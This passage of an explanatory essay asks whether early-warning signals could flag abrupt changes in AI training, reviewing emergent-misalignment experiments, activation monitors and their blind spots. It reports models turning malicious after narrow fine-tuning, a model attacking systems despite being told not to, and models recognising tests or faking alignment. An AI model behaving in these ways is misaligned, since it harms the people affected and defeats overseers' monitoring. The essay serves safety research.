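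Researchers need the untreated copy because the model's behaviour may change during this time even without the dose. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this general design a forked-run experiment. Researchers continue training several copies of one checkpoint, vary a single factor between them and compare the results.

If the gap shrinks as exp(−kn) after n steps, k is the recovery rate per step. The invented numbers below show what critical slowing down would look like.

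| Checkpoint | Rate before the dose | Gap after the dose | Gap 20 steps later | k per step | Steps to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 7 |
| 400 | 2% | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 9 |
| 600 | 2% | 1.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 14 |

The model's ordinary behaviour is the same at all three checkpoints, but the model takes twice as long to recover at the last one as at the first. A straight line through the last two recovery rates, which is appropriate for a Hopf bifurcation, reaches zero at about step 930. For a fold, the line should go through the squares of those rates, and it reaches zero at about step 730.

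Measuring the gap would take many answers. The dose raises the rate of false claims from 2 to about 8 per cent, and 20 steps later the rate has fallen to 2.4 per cent at the first checkpoint and 3.4 per cent at the last. With 1,000 answers from each copy, the standard error of the gap is about 0.3, larger than the gap of 0.20 that the developer wants to measure. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take more than 35,000 answers from each copy. The developer could avoid most of this sampling noise by reading the model's probabilities for a fixed set of honest and false answers, though those answers might not resemble what the model would write itself.

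The learning rate can also produce a false alarm. Near the bottom of a bowl with curvature c, each training step at learning rate η removes about a fraction ηc of the deviation, so k is roughly ηc. Developers often lower the learning rate during a run, and a tenfold cut would make recovery take ten times as many steps even if the bowl kept its shape. The test therefore needs the same learning rate at every checkpoint.

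An AI developer has one large advantage over a flight-test engineer. If the dose pushes a copy past the threshold and it doesn't recover, the developer can delete it and try a smaller dose on a new one. The developer could even train a copy until it crossed the threshold to check the prediction.

Using a new copy each time matters because a model can recover incompletely in ways that p doesn't show. Huang and colleagues trained models toward a behaviour, reversed it and then trained them toward it again. The models relearned the behaviour faster if the original training had been longer, even when the reversal had brought the score back to about its starting level. A model that has received one dose may therefore respond differently to the next.

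It is also unclear which state a model returns to. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes that models are "elastic": they tend to keep the behaviour they learned in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, and return to it quickly when later training is reversed. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), this account implies that more deeply aligned models revert faster. The safe behaviour would then be a displacement from the model's resting state, and a fast return would mean a fast loss of safety. Before interpreting a recovery rate, researchers therefore need to establish that the behaviour they want to protect is the resting state.

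These studies come close to the hypothetical test because they train models in one direction and then back. But they compare how easily or quickly models move each way, and don't track whether recovery slows as a control parameter nears a known threshold.

### Three kinds of variance

The passive method would look for rising variance instead, but a model's answers can vary for three different reasons:

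- **Between sampled answers:** the same model gives different answers to the same prompt because it chooses its words partly at random.
- **Between prompts:** some situations bring out the behaviour more often than others.
- **Between training runs:** models trained in the same way end up with different rates because chance affected their starting weights or the order of their examples.

For a yes-or-no behaviour with rate p, the variance of a single answer to a randomly chosen prompt is p(1 − p). It rises as p moves from 0 toward one half:

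| Rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Compared with p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 4.8 times |
| 20% | 0.16 | 16 times |
| 50% | 0.25 | 25 times |

This 25-fold rise in variance involves no slowing down. The answers are as independent at 50 per cent as at 1 per cent, and the variance depends only on p. Someone who plotted it across checkpoints could report a large early-warning signal when the behaviour had only become more common.

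Very different models can have the same total variance. If a model misbehaves on 10 per cent of its answers to every prompt, all its variance of 0.09 is between sampled answers to the same prompt. If it always misbehaves on one prompt in ten and never on the others, all of the 0.09 is between prompts. The difference matters for safety because the second model has a specific trigger, but neither kind of variance measures recovery.

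Variance between training runs is the closest match to the formula s²/(2k), because each run receives its own random pushes, like the separate yeast cultures. Researchers first have to subtract the variance that comes from sampling. If ten models all have a true rate of 10 per cent and each gives 100 answers, their measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points from sampling alone.

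The choice of scale matters too. If the runs' log-odds always have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of p is about 0.3 percentage points when p is near 1 per cent and 7.5 points when p is near 50 per cent. The variance of p therefore rises more than 600-fold between the two, even though the variance of the log-odds stays the same.

Differences in timing can increase the spread between runs even on the log-odds scale. If a behaviour starts to increase at slightly different steps in different runs, the runs will be similar before and after the increase but differ widely in the middle. Researchers would need to compare the runs before any of them had begun to change, or line them up by when the change began.

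### Proposals from physics, brains and reactors

Several groups have proposed using ideas from physics to monitor training. The most developed proposal is developmental interpretability, a research programme from 2023 that studies how a neural network's internal structure forms during training. Its founders expected much of this structure to appear in phase transitions, short periods in which a network changes qualitatively. Between transitions, behaviour should change slowly enough to extrapolate, so they hoped evaluators could use detected transitions to decide when to examine a network and perhaps when to intervene.

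The programme uses singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Its main tool, the local learning coefficient, measures how flat the loss, the error that training reduces, is around its lowest point. For a single weight w with loss w², the range of weights with a loss below ε grows as ε to the power 1/2, so the coefficient is 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, which has no curvature at its lowest point, the coefficient is 1/4.

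This resembles the flattening behind critical slowing down, but the theory describes how the best-fitting region of weights can shift suddenly as the amount of data grows. A training run instead follows one path through the weights. The founders conjectured that the two are connected.

Timaeus, the organisation set up to pursue the programme, reported in its review of 2024 that it had scaled key techniques to models with billions of parameters. The research has also broadened. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires understanding how training data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. Barez and colleagues now describe the programme's main goal as scientific explanation rather than prediction. They report that changes in the learning coefficient coincide with known developmental events, but that researchers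 matched the two after training and have not yet predicted a transition.

Another proposal compares language models to brains. The critical brain hypothesis holds that brains operate near a continuous phase transition, where small disturbances spread widely and a little input can switch the whole system's state. Proponents note that a few training steps or a single prompt can sometimes switch a model from helpful to harmful behaviour. They suggest watching for periods when the curvature of the loss changes sharply and concentrating alignment training then, since small interventions should have large effects. They predict that a model would need 10 to 100 times less training signal during such a period than afterwards.

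Sensitivity to a prompt is weak evidence for this view, because many systems far from any threshold respond strongly to the right input. If the view were correct, it would also make early warning harder, because a model that always stayed near a transition would always recover slowly, so slow recovery would not show that anything was about to change.

A third idea comes from nuclear engineering. Neutrons gradually make the steel of a reactor's pressure vessel brittle, raising the temperature below which it cracks instead of bending. Engineers calculate how long the vessel should last, but they also test its condition and can use sensors to detect the faint waves that tiny cracks send through the metal. AI developers should likewise keep monitoring a model during training, even when theory predicts that it will be safe.

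In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer propose an early-warning signal for new abilities. They track a model's loss on each of a fixed set of examples over a window of training steps and calculate the covariance matrix of the losses. A new ability should affect many examples at once, so their losses should begin to move together before the ability works well enough to notice. The signal is the variance of the matrix's eigenvalues. For two examples whose losses each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, and their variance is r². The signal therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.81 as r goes from 0.1 to 0.9.

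This signal takes little compute to calculate, but it measures how closely losses move together rather than how quickly the model recovers from a disturbance. Gradual learning of a skill could also make losses move together, so a rise in the signal doesn't necessarily mean an abrupt change is coming. The method also depends on the chosen examples. If none of them involves deception, it may miss a growing tendency to deceive.

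Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, compare alignment training to crystallisation. In their analogy, a pretrained model is like a liquid with many possible patterns of behaviour, fine-tuning acts as a seed crystal that makes it settle into one pattern, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the result. If this analogy holds for dispositions, critical slowing down may be the wrong warning sign to look for, because a liquid cooled below its freezing point can remain stable against small disturbances until a large enough seed forms, much as in noise-induced tipping.

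### Is an abrupt curve a phase transition?

All these proposals depend on what "phase transition" means. A commenter on the announcement of Timaeus asked researchers to say whether they meant only an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise, since a claim about the mechanism needs more evidence. Barez and colleagues use the term broadly for qualitative shifts, without assuming they are discontinuous.

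The way researchers score a model can make gradual improvement look abrupt. Suppose a task requires ten correct words in a row and the model gets each word right with probability q. As q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 11 to 35 to 90 per cent. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that this effect explains some reported jumps, but point to others that also appear in continuous measures and in the models' internal workings.

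A disposition measured as a percentage can look abrupt for a similar reason. If training raises the log-odds of a behaviour by a steady 0.2 per step, the behaviour's rate stays near zero for a long time and then climbs from 5 to 95 per cent in about 29 steps. The log-odds rise at the same rate throughout and no stable state disappears, so this is not a tipping point, although the curve looks like one.

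The perturbation test could distinguish this steady push from a loss of stability. Under a steady push, the log-odds of the treated and untreated copies would rise in parallel, so the gap between them would not close at any checkpoint. In a model approaching a fold, the gap would close quickly at early checkpoints and more slowly at each later one.

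## What have experiments on neural networks and language models found?

Several signals change before a training run fails or a new ability appears, but the evidence that signals change before harmful dispositions emerge is weaker. In the best-controlled comparison so far, the signal usually appeared at the same checkpoint as the harmful behaviour. A brief search found no experiment that measured whether a model's recovery slows before its dispositions change.

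### An exact threshold in gradient descent

Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, has a threshold that anyone can calculate. As noted earlier, each step near the bottom of a valley with curvature c removes a fraction ηc of the distance x from the bottom, where η is the learning rate, or step size. One step therefore changes the distance to:

new x = (1 − ηc) x

With a step size of 0.01, the multiplier is 1 − 0.01c. Disturbances die out as long as the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so the valley floor stops being stable when the curvature c reaches 200. At that point each step overshoots the bottom and lands just as far away on the other side. The table shows what happens as the curvature approaches 200, with a random push of variance 1 added at every step.

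| Curvature | Multiplier, equal to lag-1 autocorrelation | Correlation two steps apart | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 150 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| Approaching 200 | toward −1 | toward 1 | grows without limit |

The lag-1 autocorrelation falls toward −1 all the way to the threshold, instead of rising toward +1, because the weights land on the opposite side of the valley at every step. The variance and the lag-2 autocorrelation do rise once the curvature passes 100, and recovery slows as the theory requires. At a curvature of 190, a disturbance takes between six and seven steps to halve.

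Real networks often reach this threshold and keep learning. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that when a network trains on its whole dataset at every step, the curvature in the steepest direction tends to rise to about 2/η and stay near it. The loss bounces from step to step but still falls over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability. In 2022, Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee proposed that this happens because a growing oscillation pushes the weights toward flatter parts of the loss, which lowers the curvature and shrinks the oscillation. The valley in the table has no flatter parts, so the oscillation there would keep growing.

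Crossing a threshold can therefore be harmless, as in a safe bifurcation, even when the threshold is known exactly. Slow recovery would also be a poor warning sign in a network that spends much of its training at the edge of stability, as it would be in any model that always stays near a transition.

### Numerical failures during training

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability*, say that curvature measurements take too much computation for routine checks on the largest models, and that edge-of-stability analysis doesn't identify which part of a model failed first. They instead ask where a particular fault would first be detectable.

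One such fault comes from low-precision arithmetic in attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier word affects the next one. The rounding errors can be biased, so they keep pushing the weights in nearly the same direction. The consistent part of the error grows in proportion to the number of samples, n, while the random part grows in proportion to √n. If the random part is initially 50 times as large, the consistent part equals it after 2,500 samples.

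The researchers track how many directions the weights are moving in. They take the change in a weight matrix over a fixed number of steps, split it into independent directions, and calculate exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each direction's share of the squared change. The result is 4 if four directions have equal shares, and 1.06 if one direction has a 99 per cent share and another has 1 per cent.

In a run with the rounding fault deliberately introduced, the loss diverged near step 22,000. The number of update directions had collapsed thousands of steps earlier, while the loss and the size of the weights and gradients still looked normal. A control run without the fault stayed stable. The method needs this control because healthy updates also concentrate in a few directions, so only a departure from the healthy run indicates the fault.

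The same study covers routers, which send each piece of text to a few of a model's many specialised subnetworks. When a router begins to favour the same subnetworks, the spread of its probabilities narrows before counts of subnetwork use show a problem. In experiments with the rounding fault, too high a learning rate, or both, the monitors gave distinct signs of each fault thousands of steps before the loss diverged.

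These lead times are real, but they come from knowing how a fault builds up, and the theory doesn't predict the step at which the narrowing becomes visible. The warnings also concern whether training works at all, and a model could train without numerical trouble and still learn to deceive.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues first described in 2025, is the best-studied abrupt change in a model's dispositions. Fine-tuning a model on narrow data, such as insecure code, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. This change suits research on early-warning signals because it can develop within a few hundred training steps, and researchers can save the model along the way.

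*Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) gives a typical example of how fine-tuning on bad medical advice changed a model's answers. When asked to name the one thing it wanted, the model said before fine-tuning that it wished to promote the sharing of knowledge. After fine-tuning, its possible answers included a demand for all the money in a bank vault.

Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can become misaligned abruptly during fine-tuning. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In the simplest form, rank-1, the addition to a weight matrix is the product of two lists of numbers, so it can push the model's internal state along only one line. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the experiments covered several model families and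 sizes, and the models learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss slopes at the current weights, peaked shortly before misalignment rose.

Arnold and Lörch measured that delay more closely. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 397 steps with a single rank-1 addition to its weights. Every second step, they sampled answers to questions that tend to reveal misalignment. For each point in training, they compared the answers from the ten checkpoints before it with those from the ten after it. Their measure is 0 if the two sets of answers look the same and 1 if an ideal classifier could always tell them apart.

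| Quantity | Step at which it peaked |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 59 |
| Rate of change in the answers as a whole | 83 |
| Rate of change in how many answers were aligned | 97 |

By the end of training, 26 per cent of answers to the eight main test questions were misaligned, as were 35 per cent of answers to a longer list of 100 questions. The gradient norm peaked 38 steps before alignment was changing fastest, and Arnold and Lörch call this peak an early-warning signal. The usable lead is shorter, because alignment was already beginning to change at about step 83, some 24 steps after the peak, and an observer can recognise a peak only after the value has fallen again. If confirming the peak took ten steps, 14 would remain. Each comparison also covers about 20 steps on either side, which makes the timing uncertain by nearly as much as the 24-step lead.

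The step numbers come from one run on harmful data, so they don't show how often harmless fine-tuning would produce a similar gradient peak, though almost any rapid learning could. In this run, the answers also changed in length, formatting and apparent confidence, and the alignment score captured only 3 per cent of the total change. A developer could therefore use a gradient peak to detect that the model was changing quickly, but not to tell whether the change was dangerous.

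It is also unclear whether the peak precedes the underlying transition. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* considers the possibility that the peak is the transition and that behaviour changes only afterwards. A steep gradient fits a system already moving towards a new stable state better than one resting in a state that is losing stability.

The training method also affects whether there is time for a warning. Arnold and Lörch note that when they trained all the weights instead of a small set of added ones, the largest change seemed to happen within the first step.

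### One bad trait as a warning of another

Some bad traits may appear earlier than others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data. They did six runs, one each on clean, mildly harmful and strongly harmful versions of the data for each subject. They saved a checkpoint every two training steps, giving 210 to 281 per run. Another model scored the checkpoints' answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making things up) and "evil" (active malice).

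In the harmful medical runs, hallucination began to rise at step 2 and malice at steps 14 to 16. Both stayed near zero in the clean runs. Park and colleagues report that hallucination preceded malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints and propose it as a warning that would leave time to intervene.

With a checkpoint every two steps, malice began at checkpoint 7 or 8, so hallucination began at most six or seven checkpoints earlier. The reported lead is longer than that, so it can't be the gap between the starts of the two traits. It may be the gap between their peaks, but the model is already malicious before malice peaks.

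A second problem is that hallucination rose above 60 in the mathematical runs while malice stayed below 1. An alarm based on hallucination would have gone off in all four harmful runs, although malice followed in only two. Hallucination is worth detecting in its own right, but these runs don't show that it warns specifically of malice.

### Monitoring a model's internal state

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on timing, because it used many runs and included harmless ones. Its monitor uses activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text, to track seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

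The researchers calculated each trait's direction as the difference between the original model's average activation on 150 prompts that called for the trait and its average on 150 that called for the opposite. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts every ten steps and measured how far the average activation had moved along each of the seven directions. A statistical model then converted these seven numbers into an estimated share of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm when the estimate passed 6 per cent.

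They calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 runs. In 24 runs, the share of misaligned answers rose above 6 per cent. The other 12 runs used number sequences designed to cause misalignment, but the models stayed safe, so these runs served as controls. The table compares the monitor with simpler signals.

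| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along all seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along the main direction of drift only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total movement in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Movement along a single "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The monitor is accurate, but it rarely gives advance notice. Of the 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed 6 per cent in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The median lead was zero. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so when the alarm and the crossing fell at the same checkpoint, either could have come a few steps before the other.

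This timing isn't surprising, since Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor to the misalignment rate at each checkpoint, not the rate some steps later. The monitor estimates present behaviour with little computation, and they recommend using it to decide when to run a full evaluation. It may also give some earlier warning, since all five safe checkpoints it flagged came from runs that later became dangerous.

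A further experiment tested whether the monitor reacts to any change in a model. The researchers paired prompts about extreme sports with either dangerous or harmless answers, then fine-tuned the same four models on each set. Training on the dangerous answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4 to 26.4 per cent, while training on the harmless ones left the rate below 0.5 per cent. In one model, the harmless training still moved the internal state 72 per cent as far as the dangerous training did. An alarm based only on how far the state moved could easily have flagged that harmless training. The seven-trait monitor flagged only 0.9 per cent of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2 per cent of dangerous ones.

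When the researchers calibrated the monitor on the smaller models, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Recalibrating it on that model cut the misses to 16.4 per cent. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not make it reliable on those models.

A warning that arrives at the same time as the harmful behaviour can still be useful during training, because a developer can return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models had on average done 93 per cent of their learning on the intended coding task before misalignment appeared. The researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps, and in five of the seven cases that became misaligned, they could pick an earlier one that was still aligned and kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance.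 Choosing such a checkpoint requires a test that recognises the harmful behaviour once it appears.

### Variance peaks in reasoning training

Language models can also change abruptly when they learn to reason. In one common training method, a model writes out a solution and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, compare the result to freezing. At first the model can take many paths from a question to an answer. Paths that lead to rewards become more likely, and paths for different problems compete where they share a step, until the model follows one of them almost every time.

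The study found the same two stages in three systems: a simple network of linked points with no neural network, a tiny language-model-style network that solved a sliding puzzle, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the first stage, rewards rose quickly while solutions got shorter. In the second, rewards rose slowly while solutions got longer again. In the sliding puzzle, the basic structure of the solution paths seemed largely in place by the end of the first stage, while the success rate was still rising.

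Physicists often locate a transition by finding where fluctuations are largest. A process like this should produce a peak in variance, probably at the transition itself. The variance of a choice between two paths, like that of any yes-or-no behaviour, is largest when both are equally likely, so only the rise toward the peak comes before the midpoint. An observer can't identify the peak until the variance has started to fall.

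Hu and colleagues intervened at a related moment, when the competition between paths was greatest, by briefly training the model on worked examples. This improved its results on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem. The same training after the paths had frozen made the model forget much of what it had learned. The comparison is good evidence that timing matters, but it concerns the end of the competition and doesn't test whether rising variance could have predicted the beginning.

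In two other studies, the signals also appeared at the transition. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Its word statistics shifted at the same time as its output changed from random fragments to coherent words.

The other study, *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026), analysed 652 conversations between human Wikipedia editors and found rising variance in those that turned hostile. The effects were small, at 0.20 to 0.36 standard deviations. One measure compared the emotions that two speakers attached to the same words, and its variance peaked at the estimated threshold. The calculation used each speaker's later remarks as well as earlier ones, so nobody could have run it during the conversation.

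### Predicting induction heads from the training settings

An observer can sometimes predict a transition without monitoring the system for warning signs. Induction heads are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "Ada" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next. Induction heads form abruptly, early in training, and many researchers think they help models learn from examples in a prompt.

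Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes B (the number of text passages per training step) and context sizes C (the length of each passage in tokens, which are words or pieces of words). They found that induction heads begin to form after about this many steps:

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

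The formula gives about 2,800 steps when each step uses 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, and about 780 when each uses 512 passages of the same length. The predicted and observed amounts of training text correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

This resembles calculating a flutter speed from an aircraft's design. A developer can make the estimate before training starts, but the formula doesn't indicate whether the transition will happen. Induction heads never formed in models with a context of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. For 16 passages of 16 tokens, the formula would have predicted them after about 37,000 steps, but they hadn't formed after almost four million.

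The study also gives a small example of an internal change preceding a visible one. The heads' attention to the right earlier word jumped shortly before the model's accuracy at completing repeated patterns did. Part of this delay comes from the scoring, because accuracy counts only the model's first choice. The correct word's average rank among all possible words improved at about the same time as the heads formed.

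### Susceptibilities and the missing test of recovery

A susceptibility measures how strongly a system responds to a small, lasting change in its conditions. In the earlier fold example, x' = m − x², the resting value is √m, and its sensitivity to m is 1/(2√m), which is one divided by the recovery rate. As m falls from 1 to 0.01, the recovery rate falls from 2 to 0.2 and the susceptibility rises from 0.5 to 5. Measuring a suitable susceptibility could therefore reveal slowing without the need to time a recovery.

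*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In part of the training the cheese was always in one corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The researchers studied how the effective complexity of each part of the network would change if a given starting arrangement became slightly more common. They estimated this without retraining the network each time, using how two quantities vary together when the weights fluctuate around their current values.

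In the first two of the mouse's three training phases, the network responded mainly to arrangements with the cheese up and to the left of the mouse. Other arrangements began to matter during the transition to the third phase, and the susceptibilities fell late in that phase even though the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues also changed which arrangements the mouse trained on, and concluded that the arrangements prominent in the first phase help drive the later transition.

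The susceptibilities therefore show changes that don't appear in behaviour, but this is not yet evidence that they give a warning, because the clearest new pattern appeared during the transition rather than before it. They also describe the complexity of parts of a network, so the simple relation between susceptibility and recovery rate may not apply to them.

Hennick and Corlouer come closest to connecting critical slowing down with training. They say they have proved that their signal, which tracks how the losses on different examples move together, gives early warning of second-order transitions through critical slowing down. In a second-order transition, the order parameter changes continuously instead of jumping. The proof is useful only for second-order transitions, and the studies of emergent misalignment have shown that the change is fast but not whether it is second-order.

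A brief search found no experiment that ran the perturb-and-recover test from the previous section at successive checkpoints before a known change in disposition, though one may exist. The published evidence described here consists of gradient peaks, internal drift and shifts in output, none of which measures a recovery rate.

### Alarms before a repetition loop

Once a model is in use, a warning has to come within a single answer or conversation. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* tests such warnings on a simple failure, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. This failure has a clear starting point, so the researchers could measure exactly how early each alarm came, but it isn't a disposition.

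Researchers collected ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Apertus, Llama and Mistral. They trained probes, simple formulas that turn the model's activations at each token into a score. They labelled the 256 tokens before a repetitive loop as positive, so the probes had to learn signs that appear before the loop starts. The researchers set each alarm level in advance so that at most 5 per cent of healthy answers in a separate sample would trigger it, and compared the probes with alarms at random positions.

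When the probe raised an alarm in Apertus or Llama, the first alarm came before the loop more than half the time, well above the rate for random alarms. The median lead was 137 to 232 tokens, or roughly a paragraph. In Mistral, most alarms came after the loop had begun. The same kind of probe can warn of the failure in one model but only detect it after it has begun in another model of similar size.

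Ordinary accuracy scores did not show this difference. A rule that only checked whether an answer had reached the length limit separated failed answers from healthy ones almost perfectly, but it could not give any advance warning. Among 27 probes, the usual measure of classification quality poorly predicted which ones flagged the tokens just before a loop. Six simple indicators based on repeated text or the model's confidence did little better than random alarms, so the useful information seems to have been in the activations.

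Because loops are rare, many alarms would still be false, as in the example of the lakes. If 3 per cent of answers end in a loop, a probe might catch them all but also flag 5 per cent of the other answers. In 1,000 answers, it would then give 30 correct alarms and about 49 false ones. This many false alarms may be acceptable if the response to an alarm is to generate the answer again.

### A formula for when an answer will turn bad

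Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, propose a formula for how far into an answer a model will switch from desirable to undesirable content. It uses three lists of numbers from inside the model. C is the average internal state for the conversation so far. B is the average for a few examples of desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average for undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The predicted number of desirable phrases before the switch is:

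n* = [C·(D − B) / B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two states and adding the results, which measures how much the states overlap. If C overlaps more with D than with B, the answer is undesirable from the start and n* is 0. If C overlaps more with B, the answer starts out desirable, and it stays desirable if B overlaps more with itself than with D. Otherwise, each desirable phrase brings the conversation closer to the switch.

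This happens in a small invented example with B = (1, 0), D = (1.5, 1) and C = (1, −1.5). C overlaps with B by 1 and with D by 0, so the answer starts out desirable with a margin of 1. But B overlaps with D by 1.5 and with itself by only 1, so each desirable phrase reduces the margin by 0.5, and after two phrases it is zero. The exponential factor equals 1 here, and the formula also gives n* = 2. Johnson and Huo extrapolate a margin to zero, as flight-test engineers do, but their margin is a difference in overlap rather than a recovery rate.

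They tested the formula on three loaded questions, such as whether vaccines are dangerous, in seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. It correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases. This result doesn't show how accurately the formula predicts the length of a delay, because forecasts of 2 phrases and 20 phrases would both count as "delayed". The 21 cases are also not fully independent, because they reuse the same three questions and sets of example phrases. Comparing the result with a 50 per cent success rate is fair only if the two outcomes were about equally common.

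Johnson and Huo compared predicted and actual delays in a much simpler setting, a single network layer with mostly random weights. The basic formula predicted a switch at step 4, and 50 random versions of the layer switched at step 5.1 on average. Every version switched, so the test did not include any layers for which the correct prediction was no switch.

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) applies the same approach to models small enough to run on a phone. In these models, the answer to a question about vaccines or self-harm could flip depending on what the user had already asked about the shape of the Earth.

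The largest test used 207,443 chatbot turns from real conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. Johnson and Huo had published their predictions in April 2025, 11 months before the records of these conversations became public. As they predicted, a chatbot turn was more likely to be undesirable if a larger share of the earlier conversation had been undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7. The odds ratio for an undesirable user message just before the turn was 2.7, and conversation length made no clear difference.

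Publishing the predictions first protects against choosing a theory to fit the data, but this test uses labels that other researchers gave to the messages, not the formula's internal states. Johnson and Huo argue that no competing account predicts the same order of effects, though a simpler account in which no conversation tips might do so. If some conversations produce undesirable content at a steady, high rate and others at a steady, low rate, the share of undesirable content so far is the best guide to the next turn, a single message is a weaker guide, and length is no guide.

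## Could such measurements warn before an AI's dispositions change?

An AI version of the flight-test method would disturb a model at successive checkpoints, time its recovery, and stop training before the recovery rate reached zero. The argument that this could work for dispositions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some changes in an AI system's dispositions are losses of stability under a gradually changing condition.
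2. Developers can measure a variable whose recovery slows as such a change approaches.
3. They can save checkpoints close enough together to follow the slowing.
4. Recovery will therefore slow detectably, and early enough for them to act.

The word "some" makes the first premise easier to accept, but it also makes the conclusion less useful. Suppose 10 per cent of fine-tuning runs end in a dangerous change, and 30 per cent of those changes are losses of stability. A signal catches 80 per cent of these losses and goes off by chance in 5 per cent of all other runs. An alarm would then raise the probability of a dangerous change from 10 to 38 per cent, but no alarm would lower it only to 8 per cent. Developers should therefore take an alarm seriously but not be much reassured when there isn't one.

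### Instability or a new opportunity?

Emergent misalignment is the best candidate for the first premise because it develops quickly during otherwise steady training. But nobody has shown that the model leaves a stable state that disappears, and a steady push can produce an equally rapid change.

Other changes may involve no instability. A model may misbehave for the first time because it has just become able to, or because someone has given it a new tool.

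AI models can gain abilities suddenly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that there were no human defenders, and that a mistake in the network's configuration helped the models.

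AISI had told the models to break in, so this tested their ability. Suppose a model would break into networks unasked whenever doing so helped with a task, but lacked the skill. Its rate of successful break-ins would be zero at every checkpoint, even after brief training that encouraged them, so there would be no recovery time to measure. No state would lose stability when the model became skilled enough to succeed.

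Developers can partly get around this by making misbehaviour easier. A model willing to break into a network would do so when the password was obvious, long before it could defeat real defences. But this works only for misbehaviour that someone has thought of. AISI calls spotting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

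### Models that recognise a test

The second premise requires a measurement that reflects how the model behaves in real use. A capable model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently. Barez and colleagues warn that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims.

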